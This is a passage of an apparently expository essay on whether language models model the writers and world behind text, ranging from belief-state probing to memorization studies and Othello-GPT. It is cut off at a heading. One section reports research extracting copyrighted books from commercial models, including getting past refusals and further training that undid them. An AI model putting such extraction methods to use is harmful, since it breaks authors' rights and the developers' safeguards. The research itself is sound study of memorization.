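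This shows that a network can learn about authors from prediction alone when author type explains most of what they write. Real corpora are messier. Andreas's closest real example is a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit's activation predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write praise or complaints.

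Reviewers usually say fairly openly whether they liked something, so this latent state is easy to infer from the text. Holding a unit at an extreme value also raises the same doubt as the Golden Gate Bridge experiment.

Andreas's evidence about desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer online is wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts included the answers. Andreas takes this as evidence that models represent an author's goal of telling the truth. The results fit equally well with models recognizing a kind of document, since text that mentions professors tends to be more accurate whatever the author wants.

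He acknowledges failures. Given the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", a version of GPT-3 added that she always made it for the narrator as a child. The continuation is grammatical, but no author with coherent beliefs would write it.

Andreas also describes a difference between a model and a writer, which the equation illustrates. A real paid reviewer knows about the money before writing anything, but a model writing a review from scratch starts without a commitment to either type of reviewer. It produces "masterpiece" with a probability of 20%, the word's overall frequency. If it does produce the word, the best continuation then treats the reviewer as 60% likely to be paid.

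### Predictors, imitators and simulators

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that the task of predicting human writing does not cap a network's abilities at the level of the writers, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can write "8633, 89, 97" by starting from the two primes and multiplying them, but a predictor that sees only 8633 has to factor it to predict the rest. Likewise, scientists write up a result after running the experiment, whereas a predictor would have to foresee the result.

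Predicting which mistake a careless person will make also requires detailed knowledge of that person, even though they make it without effort. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone person by guessing each mistake correctly, and who needn't be error-prone herself.

Yudkowsky is right that the training task can reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the text. But training a network on a hard task doesn't guarantee that it will learn to do it. He himself says that GPT obviously won't predict the prime factors of large numbers. When a text lists such numbers with their factors, a network can only spread its probability over plausible primes, which leaves its loss high. Networks may be similarly unable to infer many of the hidden causes of text, including some of the mental ones.

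A LessWrong reviewer of the essay objected that its title makes a claim about what GPTs are, while its arguments concern only the task they are trained on. The objection seems fair. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise treats prediction as a description of an AI at one level, and argues that people are also predictors at that level, since their brains predict what they will sense next.

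Yudkowsky also rejected the description of language models as simulators, which many people on the same forum favour. On the simulator account, a trained network is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like things that obey those laws. Physics governs a burglar without sharing his aims. Similarly, a network can continue a story about a smuggler and the guard trying to stop him, and capture both men's aims without having either. The network's ability limits how clever its characters can be, but a strong network can still write characters who are less clever.

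Andreas reached a similar conclusion about his encyclopedia network, which could write like one type of author without being that type itself. Proponents of the process view can therefore use the simulator account to argue that a model represents many people's intentions, while leaving open whether it has any of its own.

Yudkowsky disagrees with it partly about which factor in the equation matters more. Simulation corresponds to p(next | text, z), or what a given writer would put next. Yudkowsky thinks p(z | text), working out who the writer is, is usually harder. He says anyone can make up a string of nonsense words, but a mind that gave a 20% probability to the exact next word would have to know the person making them up extraordinarily well.

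The equation doesn't require the network to run through the writer's thoughts in order, though the word "simulator" can also suggest this. The network can use any summary of the writer that gives good probabilities, just as a life insurer can predict deaths quite accurately without simulating its customers' bodies.

### Looking for belief states inside a network

To test whether a network tracks p(z | text), researchers need text whose latent states they know. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated theirs with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states, with fixed probabilities, and emits a token at each move. An observer who knows those probabilities but sees only the tokens can work out how likely each hidden state is. The resulting list of probabilities, η, is the belief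 state. (The term doesn't imply that a network believes anything.) After each new token x, the ideal observer updates it:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is the "masterpiece" calculation repeated at every token, with a hidden state that can change.

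One of their examples is a process that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, over and over. Suppose an observer starts reading at an unknown point. After "01", the next digit must be the random one. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The best prediction for the next digit is therefore fifty-fifty in both cases, but the predictions for the digit after that differ. After "01" and any further digit, the next must be 0, while after "10" and another 0, the next must be 1. So good prediction over a whole text can depend on keeping track of differences that don't affect the next token.

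Recurrent networks read one token at a time and carry a summary forward. An older theorem implies that such a network must keep all such differences in its summary to predict as well as possible. Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, can look back at the whole text at each step, so Shai and colleagues treat the idea as a hypothesis about them.

They trained their first transformer on data from Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the correct beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. The fractal became clearer during training and also appeared in data left out of the fitting. When they shuffled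 which belief went with which text, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fitting procedure hadn't created it.

In Mess3, each belief implies a different next-token prediction, so the network might have represented only the predictions. The researchers could test this with a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same next-token prediction. Distances between the ideal observer's beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances inside the network, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31%. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

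These results meet the information condition but not the use condition, because the researchers didn't change the activations and watch the output. Optimal prediction also doesn't require this layout. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. The processes are also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A belief state for all of English would have far more dimensions than any network has room for.

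*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports belief states in recurrent networks as well as in transformers, and describes how transformers build them using attention, the mechanism that combines information across tokens.

Ordinary text has many hidden causes, such as the topic, the writer's mood and who is paying. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained networks on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Representing every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately would take 10. About 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations, although nothing in the data marked the processes as separate.

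The researchers then added noise that linked the processes, so that tracking them separately lost some accuracy. The networks still tracked them separately at first, and expanded their representations later if the lost accuracy was large enough. This supports the argument from economy, but it also shows that a network may use a simpler, less accurate approximation for a while. A network that tracked a reviewer's honesty and enthusiasm separately, for example, would misjudge how often they go together.

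Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran the test on text closer to English. He had a small Google model write ordinary prose while he nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. He arranged the directions in a ring and switched to a neighbouring one about every 20 tokens. He then trained a new, smaller model on the prose alone. A probe on that model's activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the first model.

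A comparison model trained on text with the same eight directions but no ring reached 52%. So most of the success came from recognizing the signs of each direction, and only a little from learning how one follows another. But the new model had learned something about the ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders of the eight states, the true one fitted its activations best, which wasn't so for the comparison model.

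The strongest evidence from full-size language models comes from Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six ordinary open models, with up to about nine billion weights, long strings made up of two or three different letters and generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them in training. A language model therefore had to infer both the process and its current state from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states with best scores between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

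Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations, inserting a different belief state over the last ten tokens. The models' predictions moved towards what that belief implied, but inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. This comes much closer to meeting the use condition but doesn't fully meet it, because a belief state contains the next-token prediction, and that part alone could have moved the output. The researchers say it is unresolved whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

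The models' own predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B, the model studied most closely, typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters. The smallest model sometimes did no better than a method that uses only the last letter. Yet the predictions that researchers decoded from the middle layers were usually better than the models' own output. Testing behaviour alone would therefore have suggested that the models relied on a shortcut, and would have missed information in the activations that the models did not use. The probe scores also call for some caution, because they were surprisingly high even on strings with no long-range pattern to track.

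Together, these experiments are strong evidence that next-token prediction can teach a network more than which tokens go together. They don't show how much of this happens with human writing, where nobody can calculate the ideal belief. In a board game, the hidden state is the position, which is easier to check than the beliefs and aims of a real writer. This is why a network trained on Othello became a well-known test case.

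In *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues accept that language models contain some latent structure, but argue that nothing in the training objective forces it to be causally consistent. In a game they designed, agents with direct access to the game's state won about 79% of the time, while language models won 11%. But the agents had also trained on the game, so the gap is weak evidence of what language models infer from text.

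### States that text can't separate

Even a perfect predictor has no use for a distinction that never affects the text. Imagine a paid reviewer who has learned to write exactly like a sincere one. Every possible review is then equally likely from either, so reading the review leaves the odds where they were:

p(paid | text) / p(sincere | text) = p(paid) / p(sincere)

A learner couldn't even find out from the reviews how common such impostors are, because any proportion would produce the same corpus.

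The problem also arises when paid and sincere reviewers do write differently. Suppose 25% of reviewers are paid instead of 20%, "masterpiece" appears in 4% of sincere reviews and 68% of paid ones, and links appear in 3.6% and 35.6% respectively. The word still appears in 20% of all reviews and a link in 11.6%, and a link still follows the word in 30.8% of the reviews that contain it. But a reviewer who uses the word is now 85% likely to be paid, instead of 60%. Two models could therefore predict both features of the text perfectly and still disagree widely about how likely a reviewer is to be paid.

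A third clue, independent of the others within each type, would generally be enough to determine the numbers. Real text offers far more than three clues, which helps the argument. But the result depends on that independence and on there being exactly two types. Even then, the learner would have found only two groups of reviews. It would need other text, such as journalism about fake reviews, to connect one of the groups with payment.

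Shai and colleagues described a general version of this problem in 2024. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same stream of tokens, so the tokens alone don't determine which model produced them. They expect networks to learn the smallest such model, which distinguishes two histories only if they lead to different predictions about later tokens. Training a network to predict text can therefore lead it to model the causes of the text, but only in as much detail as the text reflects.

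Alaswad and colleagues doubt that more data will remove the ambiguity unless something else favours one explanation over another. The network's own biases might do this, as the bias toward separate factors did in the 2026 experiment, but a bias toward simple explanations won't always favour the true one, because people's motives are often complicated.

A related proof by Merrill and colleagues shows that when meaning depends on context, a model can't be guaranteed to recover all of it from text. A model could still get most meanings right.

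## How much of what models write is copied or recombined

Part of the dispute is about how much of their output models copy or recombine, which researchers can measure. Suppose a model explains the ending of *Great Expectations*. It might repeat a sentence of Angus Calder's word for word, paraphrase him, or combine his point with another critic's remark about weekly magazines in a new paragraph. All three are compatible with the reflection view, which allows for recombination. That view is harder to defend when a model produces something correct that closely resembles nothing in its corpus, such as a translation of the novel's last line into a language invented after the model was trained.

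### Copying word for word

In the standard test for memorized text, researchers prompt a model with 50 consecutive tokens from a document in its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50, or about 38 words. A model that hasn't stored the passage is very unlikely to reproduce that much of it by luck.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used a version that gives a probability instead of a yes or no. They multiplied the probabilities that a model gave to each correct token in turn:

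p = P(token₅₁ | tokens 1–50) × P(token₅₂ | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token₁₀₀ | tokens 1–99)

A passage counted as memorized if the model's probability p of writing all 50 tokens was at least 0.1%, or about once in a thousand tries. That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token. The small Llama 2 model that had more or less memorized the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* averaged about 77%. At that rate, the chance of getting 50 tokens in a row is about two in a million, so the test misses a good deal of partial memorization.

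The test rarely gives false alarms, though. When Cooper and colleagues tried it on books published in 2025, after the training cutoff for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, no passage came close to the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

They then ran the test through the full text of 200 books, moving ten characters at a time, on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, had memorized perhaps 0.6% of passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. But the share varied greatly between books. The model had memorized practically all of *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*.

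Llama 3.1 70B wrote out almost the whole of the Harry Potter book when given the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and, later, the chapter headings. The researchers supplied the headings because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter, and they used a search for the most probable continuation. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

Models probably memorize popular books so thoroughly in part because people quote and repost them. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, still reproduced a few parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In those parts, Coates was quoting famous passages that appear all over the internet, including ones from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

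Commercial assistants have memorized books too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure doesn't show that it had memorized less. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) found that some commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of certain copyrighted books after further training. A model's refusal to recite a book is therefore weak evidence that the book isn't stored in its weights.

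Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama was already known to have memorized, but most of their attempts still recovered 10% of a book or less. All these figures also come from deliberate efforts to make models recite, so they show what models have stored but are a poor guide to how much of an ordinary answer is copied.

### How much a model can store

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that converses intelligently by lookup alone. It searches a database of all possible exchanges for what the user has just typed and prints the stored reply. Millière and Buckner discuss Blockhead because many sceptics suspect that language models work similarly. They argue that models aren't literally Blockheads, partly because a model can memorize only a limited amount.

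Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training small models on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each random token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704 bits. If a trained model's total loss on the sequence, measured in bits, is 100, the model has memorized the other 604. For a whole dataset, the calculation is:

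memorized bits = N × S × log₂ V − Σ (−log₂ p(xᵢ))

N is the number of sequences, S is their length, V is the vocabulary size, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the trained model gives sequence xᵢ. As the researchers used larger datasets, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter (or weight). The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to store each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 memorized bits per parameter.

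At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes, or roughly 2,000 times what the model could store. Even if the text could be compressed to a tenth of its size, only about half a percent of it would fit. The corpus was probably larger than 7 terabytes, since an English token averages about four characters, and that would make the fraction even smaller.

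Estimates of capacity depend on how researchers measure it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure of 3.6 with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, from models trained on made-up facts. Morris and colleagues also took their measurement on models at least 400 times smaller than the one in the calculation above. But even if a large model could store ten times as much per parameter, about 95% of the compressed corpus wouldn't fit.

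Blockhead would need far more storage than that, because it has to hold every conversation people might have as well as those they have had. If there were only ten sensible choices for each token, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible replies of 50 tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 31 gigabytes, enough for some 60,000 novels of half a million characters each if it stored nothing else. A model can therefore reproduce *Harry Potter* from beginning to end and still be unable to store most of its training text.

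The capacity limit also leaves room for recombination. Some children's books have pages cut into three strips, so a reader can combine any head, body and legs. With ten of each, 30 drawings make 1,000 characters. A model that recombined a modest stock of stored phrases and sentence patterns could likewise produce endless new text. The argument from capacity therefore rules out only the crudest form of the reflection view.

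Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text, after removing duplicates. The models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then started to get better at predicting text they hadn't seen. With a large enough dataset, they completed passages from their training data no more often than new ones. Their remaining correct completions must then have come from general patterns, much as a model might calculate 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen the answer. This fits the process view's argument that limited capacity leads a network to learn something more compact than the passages themselves. But that could be a stock of common phrases instead of a model of the writers or the world.

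### New wording

To find out how much of a model's text is new, researchers need its training data, which few developers publish. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used OLMo and Pythia, two model families with open training data, and searched that data for every run of four, five or six words the models wrote. The tasks, with 250 prompts each, were finishing a story, writing a line of poetry and solving a practical problem with everyday objects.

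In the poetry task, 41% of the five-word sequences written by OLMo-7B, a base model, did not appear in its training data, compared with 36% of those in the task's reference lines. The post-trained version of OLMo-7B reached 71%. On the practical problems, new sequences made up a slightly smaller share of both versions' output (52% and 56%) than of the reference answers (60%).

The paper's main finding is that models' text is less novel than human text, but its novelty score combines how new the wording is with GPT-4o's rating of the text's quality. The base model's poetry scored low mainly because of its quality, which was rated 0.39 out of 1, against 0.63 for the reference lines. The post-trained version's quality was rated 0.62, and its overall novelty score was higher than the references'. Post-training seems to have made this model's poetry better and less like its sources, although the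 researchers compared only one pair of base and post-trained models.

New wording is easy to produce. When Padmakumar and colleagues made OLMo-7B choose its words more randomly, it produced more new sequences, and eventually the writing got worse. In a string of random words, nearly 100% of the sequences would be new. The same would be true of a famous poem with every fifth word replaced, because every run of five words would contain a change. Counting new sequences can rule out verbatim copying, but it misses close paraphrase and doesn't distinguish a new idea from an old one in new words.

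Searching for matching strings can't measure how much models paraphrase. Paraphrase may still be common, since tracing work by Grosse and colleagues suggests that larger models draw more on a source's theme than on its wording. A model could write a paragraph about Pip and Estella entirely in new sentences and still take its whole opinion from Calder.

### Following rules for an invented language

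Researchers can test whether models do more than recombine text by setting tasks whose correct answers look unlike any existing text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models in plain English, without giving examples of the desired output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, counting Qwen3 with and without a written chain of reasoning as two separate models. Each of the five models produced 50 outputs per task.

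In one set of tasks, the models wrote stories of about 20 sentences. One prompt asked for a story in English. Another listed pairs of letters that are rare in English, but still asked for an English story. A third listed the same pairs, described them as the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story in that language. The researchers measured what share of the letter pairs in each story came from the list. The table gives the median share for four of the models.

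| Model | English story | Rare pairs listed, English story | Rare pairs listed, story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.002 | 0.566 |
| OLMo 2 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0 | 0.021 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3 (base model) | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 |

The figures for the first three models exclude surrounding material such as English commentary, while Llama's come from its raw output. For GPT-4o, listing the pairs in the prompt made almost no difference, but when the prompt also told it to use them, they made up more than half of the text. If models merely repeated odd material from the prompt, both prompts would have produced similar stories.

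This shows that the three models responded to the list's purpose, but they may not have done anything difficult with the list, because a model could score well by copying pairs from the prompt in any order. Zimmerman and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompts differed in more than the role of the list.

Another set of tasks made copying less useful. The models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every clause and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the instructions also asked for the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first, all five models produced less similar pairs of verbs. Verbs that appear close together in ordinary English are usually related, so the models moved away from the usual pattern.

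The translation tasks are the best evidence, because they have answer keys. In one, the models had to translate between two invented languages. The ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, where the past takes "-jx". The second language also describes relatives in terms of time, so "Mary's mother" becomes "she-before-Mary", or "pxmqiMary". "Mary spoke to her mother. Her mother smiled." should therefore come out as:

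Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx.

A model that carried over the verb endings would put both events in the future. Getting everything right requires applying about 15 rules at once. All five models came closer to the answer than random strings did. This is weak evidence, because the answer contains "Mary" and the original's verb stems, so a model could get fairly close by copying them. Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally produced exact answers, which are much harder to explain as copying.

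A harder translation task used digits and punctuation. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes "354075608095!", in which 354 means "her", 0 is a space, 756 is "mother's", 8 is "cat", 95 is "was" and the exclamation mark shows that the feeling is happy. The prompt spelled out the numbers and symbols as words, so the models had no characters to copy. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.

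The researchers also checked whether the models could have had prior exposure to the answers. They searched eight large training corpora for phrases from the prompts and answers. A paraphrase of one rule turned up a few times, in an embroidery manual and a forum thread about email links, neither related to invented languages. They also tried to predict the next piece of the translations from word-sequence statistics in these corpora, which almost never worked. The companies behind GPT-4o and Qwen3 don't publish their training data, so these checks can't fully rule out exposure. During early trials, ChatGPT seemed to retain fragments of one rule weeks later, though the researchers think it very unlikely that this affected the results.

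They argue only against a strong version of the stochastic parrot view, which holds that statistics about which tokens go together, and similar surface patterns, explain everything models do. To refute it, they need only some outputs that such patterns can't explain. They don't claim to have shown reasoning or humanlike understanding, and because they looked only at outputs, they can't say what the models represented internally. The results also don't bear on Bender and colleagues' original claim that no communicative intent lies behind a model's text.

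Llama 3's poor results matter because it was the only base model in the study, and so the closest to a pure next-token predictor. Its stories in the new language contained slightly more rare pairs than its ordinary stories, but the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish them from those it wrote after merely seeing the list. It did respond to the instruction about unrelated verbs. Zimmerman and colleagues see signs of imperfect rule-following in this, which seems fair, but the clear successes all came from models with post-training. The experiment doesn't show whether Llama failed only because the prompts were instructions or because it couldn't apply the rules. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some language models go beyond surface patterns, but much weaker evidence that predicting text is enough to make them do so.

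A sceptic could also reply that this kind of task wasn't new, even though the languages were. The web has plenty of ciphers, grammar exercises and language puzzles. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated sceptic who thinks that models succeed by interpolation, on cases similar enough to their training examples, and fail on cases that are less similar. This position is hard to refute unless the sceptic says in advance what counts as similar enough.

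Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling what a model learns from. Millière and Buckner cite work by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. The models still made subjects and verbs agree in new sentences where many words came between them. They had therefore learned a rule that extends beyond their examples, though it is much simpler than the rules of the invented languages. New mathematical proofs are also hard to explain as interpolation, but the systems that find them learn from much more than text.

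### When the familiar answer is wrong

A counterfactual task keeps the procedure of a familiar task but changes one of its conventions, so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In base ten, 27 + 35 is 62, but in base nine it is 63. A model that has learned the procedure should be able to adapt it, while one that relies on remembered answers will tend to give the usual answer.

The translation between invented languages partly works this way, because "-qw" changes its meaning from one language to the other. The digit version goes further by giving new uses to symbols that models have seen millions of times, and every model did worse on it. GPT-4o did well on the letter version and almost completely failed the digit version, although the two have a similar number of rules. Some of the drop may be ordinary difficulty, since a person would also struggle to read "95" as "was". But Zimmerman and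 colleagues found more generally that models had the most trouble when they couldn't use familiar forms in familiar ways.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, such as GPT-4's trouble deciphering messages that were unlikely sentences. Zimmerman and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, in which strong scores on school mathematics problems could fall when the researchers made controlled changes to them. Millière and Buckner say that superficial changes to a task's phrasing or structure can make performance collapse, which suggests that some high scores depend on the task being familiar. The models in the invented-language study date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4 is older, so these results can't show how strongly familiar text affects the leading models of late 2026.

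Failing a counterfactual task doesn't prove that a model has only memorized the usual version. Millière and Buckner point out that a system can have an ability and fail to show it for some unrelated reason. Zimmerman and colleagues speculate that a model that fails these tasks may have learned an abstract rule but still write a more familiar continuation. Balcells and colleagues found a gap between models' activations and their output, which offers some support for this.

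Researchers could test this on the digit language by probing a model's activations for the tense or owner that a sentence should express. If the activations contain the right tense when the output is wrong, and changing them changes the tense the model writes, then the model represents at least that part of the sentence's meaning but fails to express it. If the activations contain only the familiar reading of the digits, the sceptic's explanation is better.

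## Whether models represent the world that text describes

The tests with invented languages measured only what models write. Researchers often use board games, street maps and planets to compare what a network represents with the world, because in these cases they know exactly what is hidden from the network.

### What counts as a world model

A world model, in the minimal sense, is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain and on which the language model's success depends. A street map preserves structure because corners next to each other in the city are next to each other on the map. The second condition matters because a model could contain such a representation without using it, just as a tourist can carry a map but follow the crowd.

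Many people require more than this before they call something a world model. Some require global coherence, meaning that the parts fit together into a single map, so that two routes to the same corner lead to the same point on it. Others require simulation, meaning that the representation can be used to work out what would happen in a new situation, such as a bridge closing.

Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) describes a scale, proposed by Andreas, that orders models by the questions they can answer. Her example is the solar system. A look-up table gives only the answers someone has stored in it. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. People who disagree about whether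 language models have world models are often thinking of different steps on this scale.

### A network that learned Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change to the player's colour.

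In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games written as lists of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5". A simulator had generated the games by choosing legal moves at random, so they contained no strategy. The network was given no information about the board, the two players or the colours of the discs. The four centre squares never appear in the lists because they are full from the start, but the discs on them keep changing colour. When Black opens at E3, for example, the disc on E4 turns black. The board is therefore a latent state, and a network that loses track of it is likely to predict legal moves poorly.

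The trained Othello network made an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training, according to The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* Li and colleagues then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read "black", "white" or "empty" from the network's activations. Linear probes had an error rate of more than 20%, compared with as low as 1.7% for nonlinear probes, according to Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*.

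In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell explains that she wasn't impressed at first, because a powerful enough probe could compute the board from a mere record of the moves. She changed her mind when Neel Nanda and colleagues got linear probes to work with 99.5% accuracy by relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours" and swapping the two labels after every move. The network had apparently learned one set of rules for whoever was playing, rather than separate rules for Black and White. A linear probe can't capture "black" in such a network, because it means "mine" on some turns and "yours" on others. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

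To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probes read a slightly different position. The post *Large language models learn to represent the world* describes the procedure. Nanda and colleagues needed only to add a vector:

h′ = h + γw

Here h is the network's activation vector, w is the probe's direction for the desired state of a square, and γ sets the strength of the change. If this edit changes a disc from "yours" to "mine", the network should stop predicting moves that depended on capturing it. Its predictions did change to fit the altered board, so Othello-GPT meets the use condition as well as the information condition.

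The result doesn't seem to depend on one small network. A 2025 replication with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features of it. This confirms that the models encode the layout, though the interventions are still better evidence.

### The same moves on different boards

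One reader of Mitchell's posts objected that a list of moves completely determines the board, so the board is just a statistical property of the moves. The objection has some force, because the moves do determine the board in ordinary Othello, and that makes it hard to distinguish a summary of the text from a model of something behind it.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, avoided this problem by changing the rules. In one of their variants, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour. Many lists of moves are legal in both this variant and ordinary Othello, but leave discs of different colours on the board. The researchers trained small transformers on 40 million unlabelled games, half from each version. While a list fits both games, the best prediction averages over the two, as it did over paid and sincere reviewers.

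The two games share most of a board representation in the network, since a probe trained on one game could alter the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probe. The network represented a square differently in the two games roughly in proportion to how often the games differ on that square. Chawla and colleagues also traced a small circuit in the middle layers that selects between the two sets of rules. Before they intervened, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received about 48% of the probability on moves legal in just one of the games. Steering the circuit one way raised this share to 68%, and steering it the other way cut it to 1%. Steering a neighbouring component in the same way had no effect.

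In another experiment, half the games followed the same rules as the rest but used a scrambled code for the squares. The network's representations of the two versions looked unrelated until the researchers rotated one to line up with the other. Their similarity was then 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random representations treated the same way. When the researchers applied a single rotation to the activations for an ordinary game, the network predicted the right moves in the scrambled code. This is difficult to explain if the network had learned a property of the tokens.

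The network largely failed to keep track of a possible board when doing so almost never improved its predictions in training. In a third variant, players delete trapped discs, which produces so many different games that hardly any are also legal in ordinary Othello. The researchers expected only about 19 of 20 million games to be ambiguous after ten moves. When the network was given an ambiguous list of moves, the ordinary board could still be read from its activations with 99% accuracy, but accuracy for the variant's board fell to about 67%.

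### A bag of heuristics

None of this shows how the network works out the board. A person would apply one rule to every line of discs. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), a post on work by a group of trainee researchers, reported that Othello-GPT instead relied on many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. One neuron had the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "yours". Another had the rule that if B4 doesn't come before A4 in the list of moves, then B4 is empty. Some of the rules are often wrong, and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board. The evidence didn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact procedure.

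Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules by fitting each neuron with a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees described 913 of 2,048 neurons well. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced these neurons with their trees, but much less accurately when they removed the neurons.

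They also switched off neurons whose rules identified a square as playable along one particular line. Away from the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to under 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases where the move depended on that line, compared with 0.8% of cases where a different line made it legal. The tenfold difference shows that the neurons do what their rules suggest. But the move usually kept a good part of its probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising that it is legal.

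"Bag of heuristics" makes this sound more superficial than it is. A neuron that responds when H3 is playable, because G4 holds an opponent's disc and F5 holds the player's own, correctly applies the rules of Othello to one case. It also responds to the board rather than the list of moves, whereas the rule about B4 coming before A4 concerns only the list.

The network seems to lack the general rule behind the instances. Someone who knows Othello can play on a 10×10 board straight away, and Mitchell doubts that a collection of rules about particular squares could adapt like that. By her standard, Othello-GPT uses a representation that is relevant to its task, but nobody has shown that the representation is abstract.

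### The streets of Manhattan

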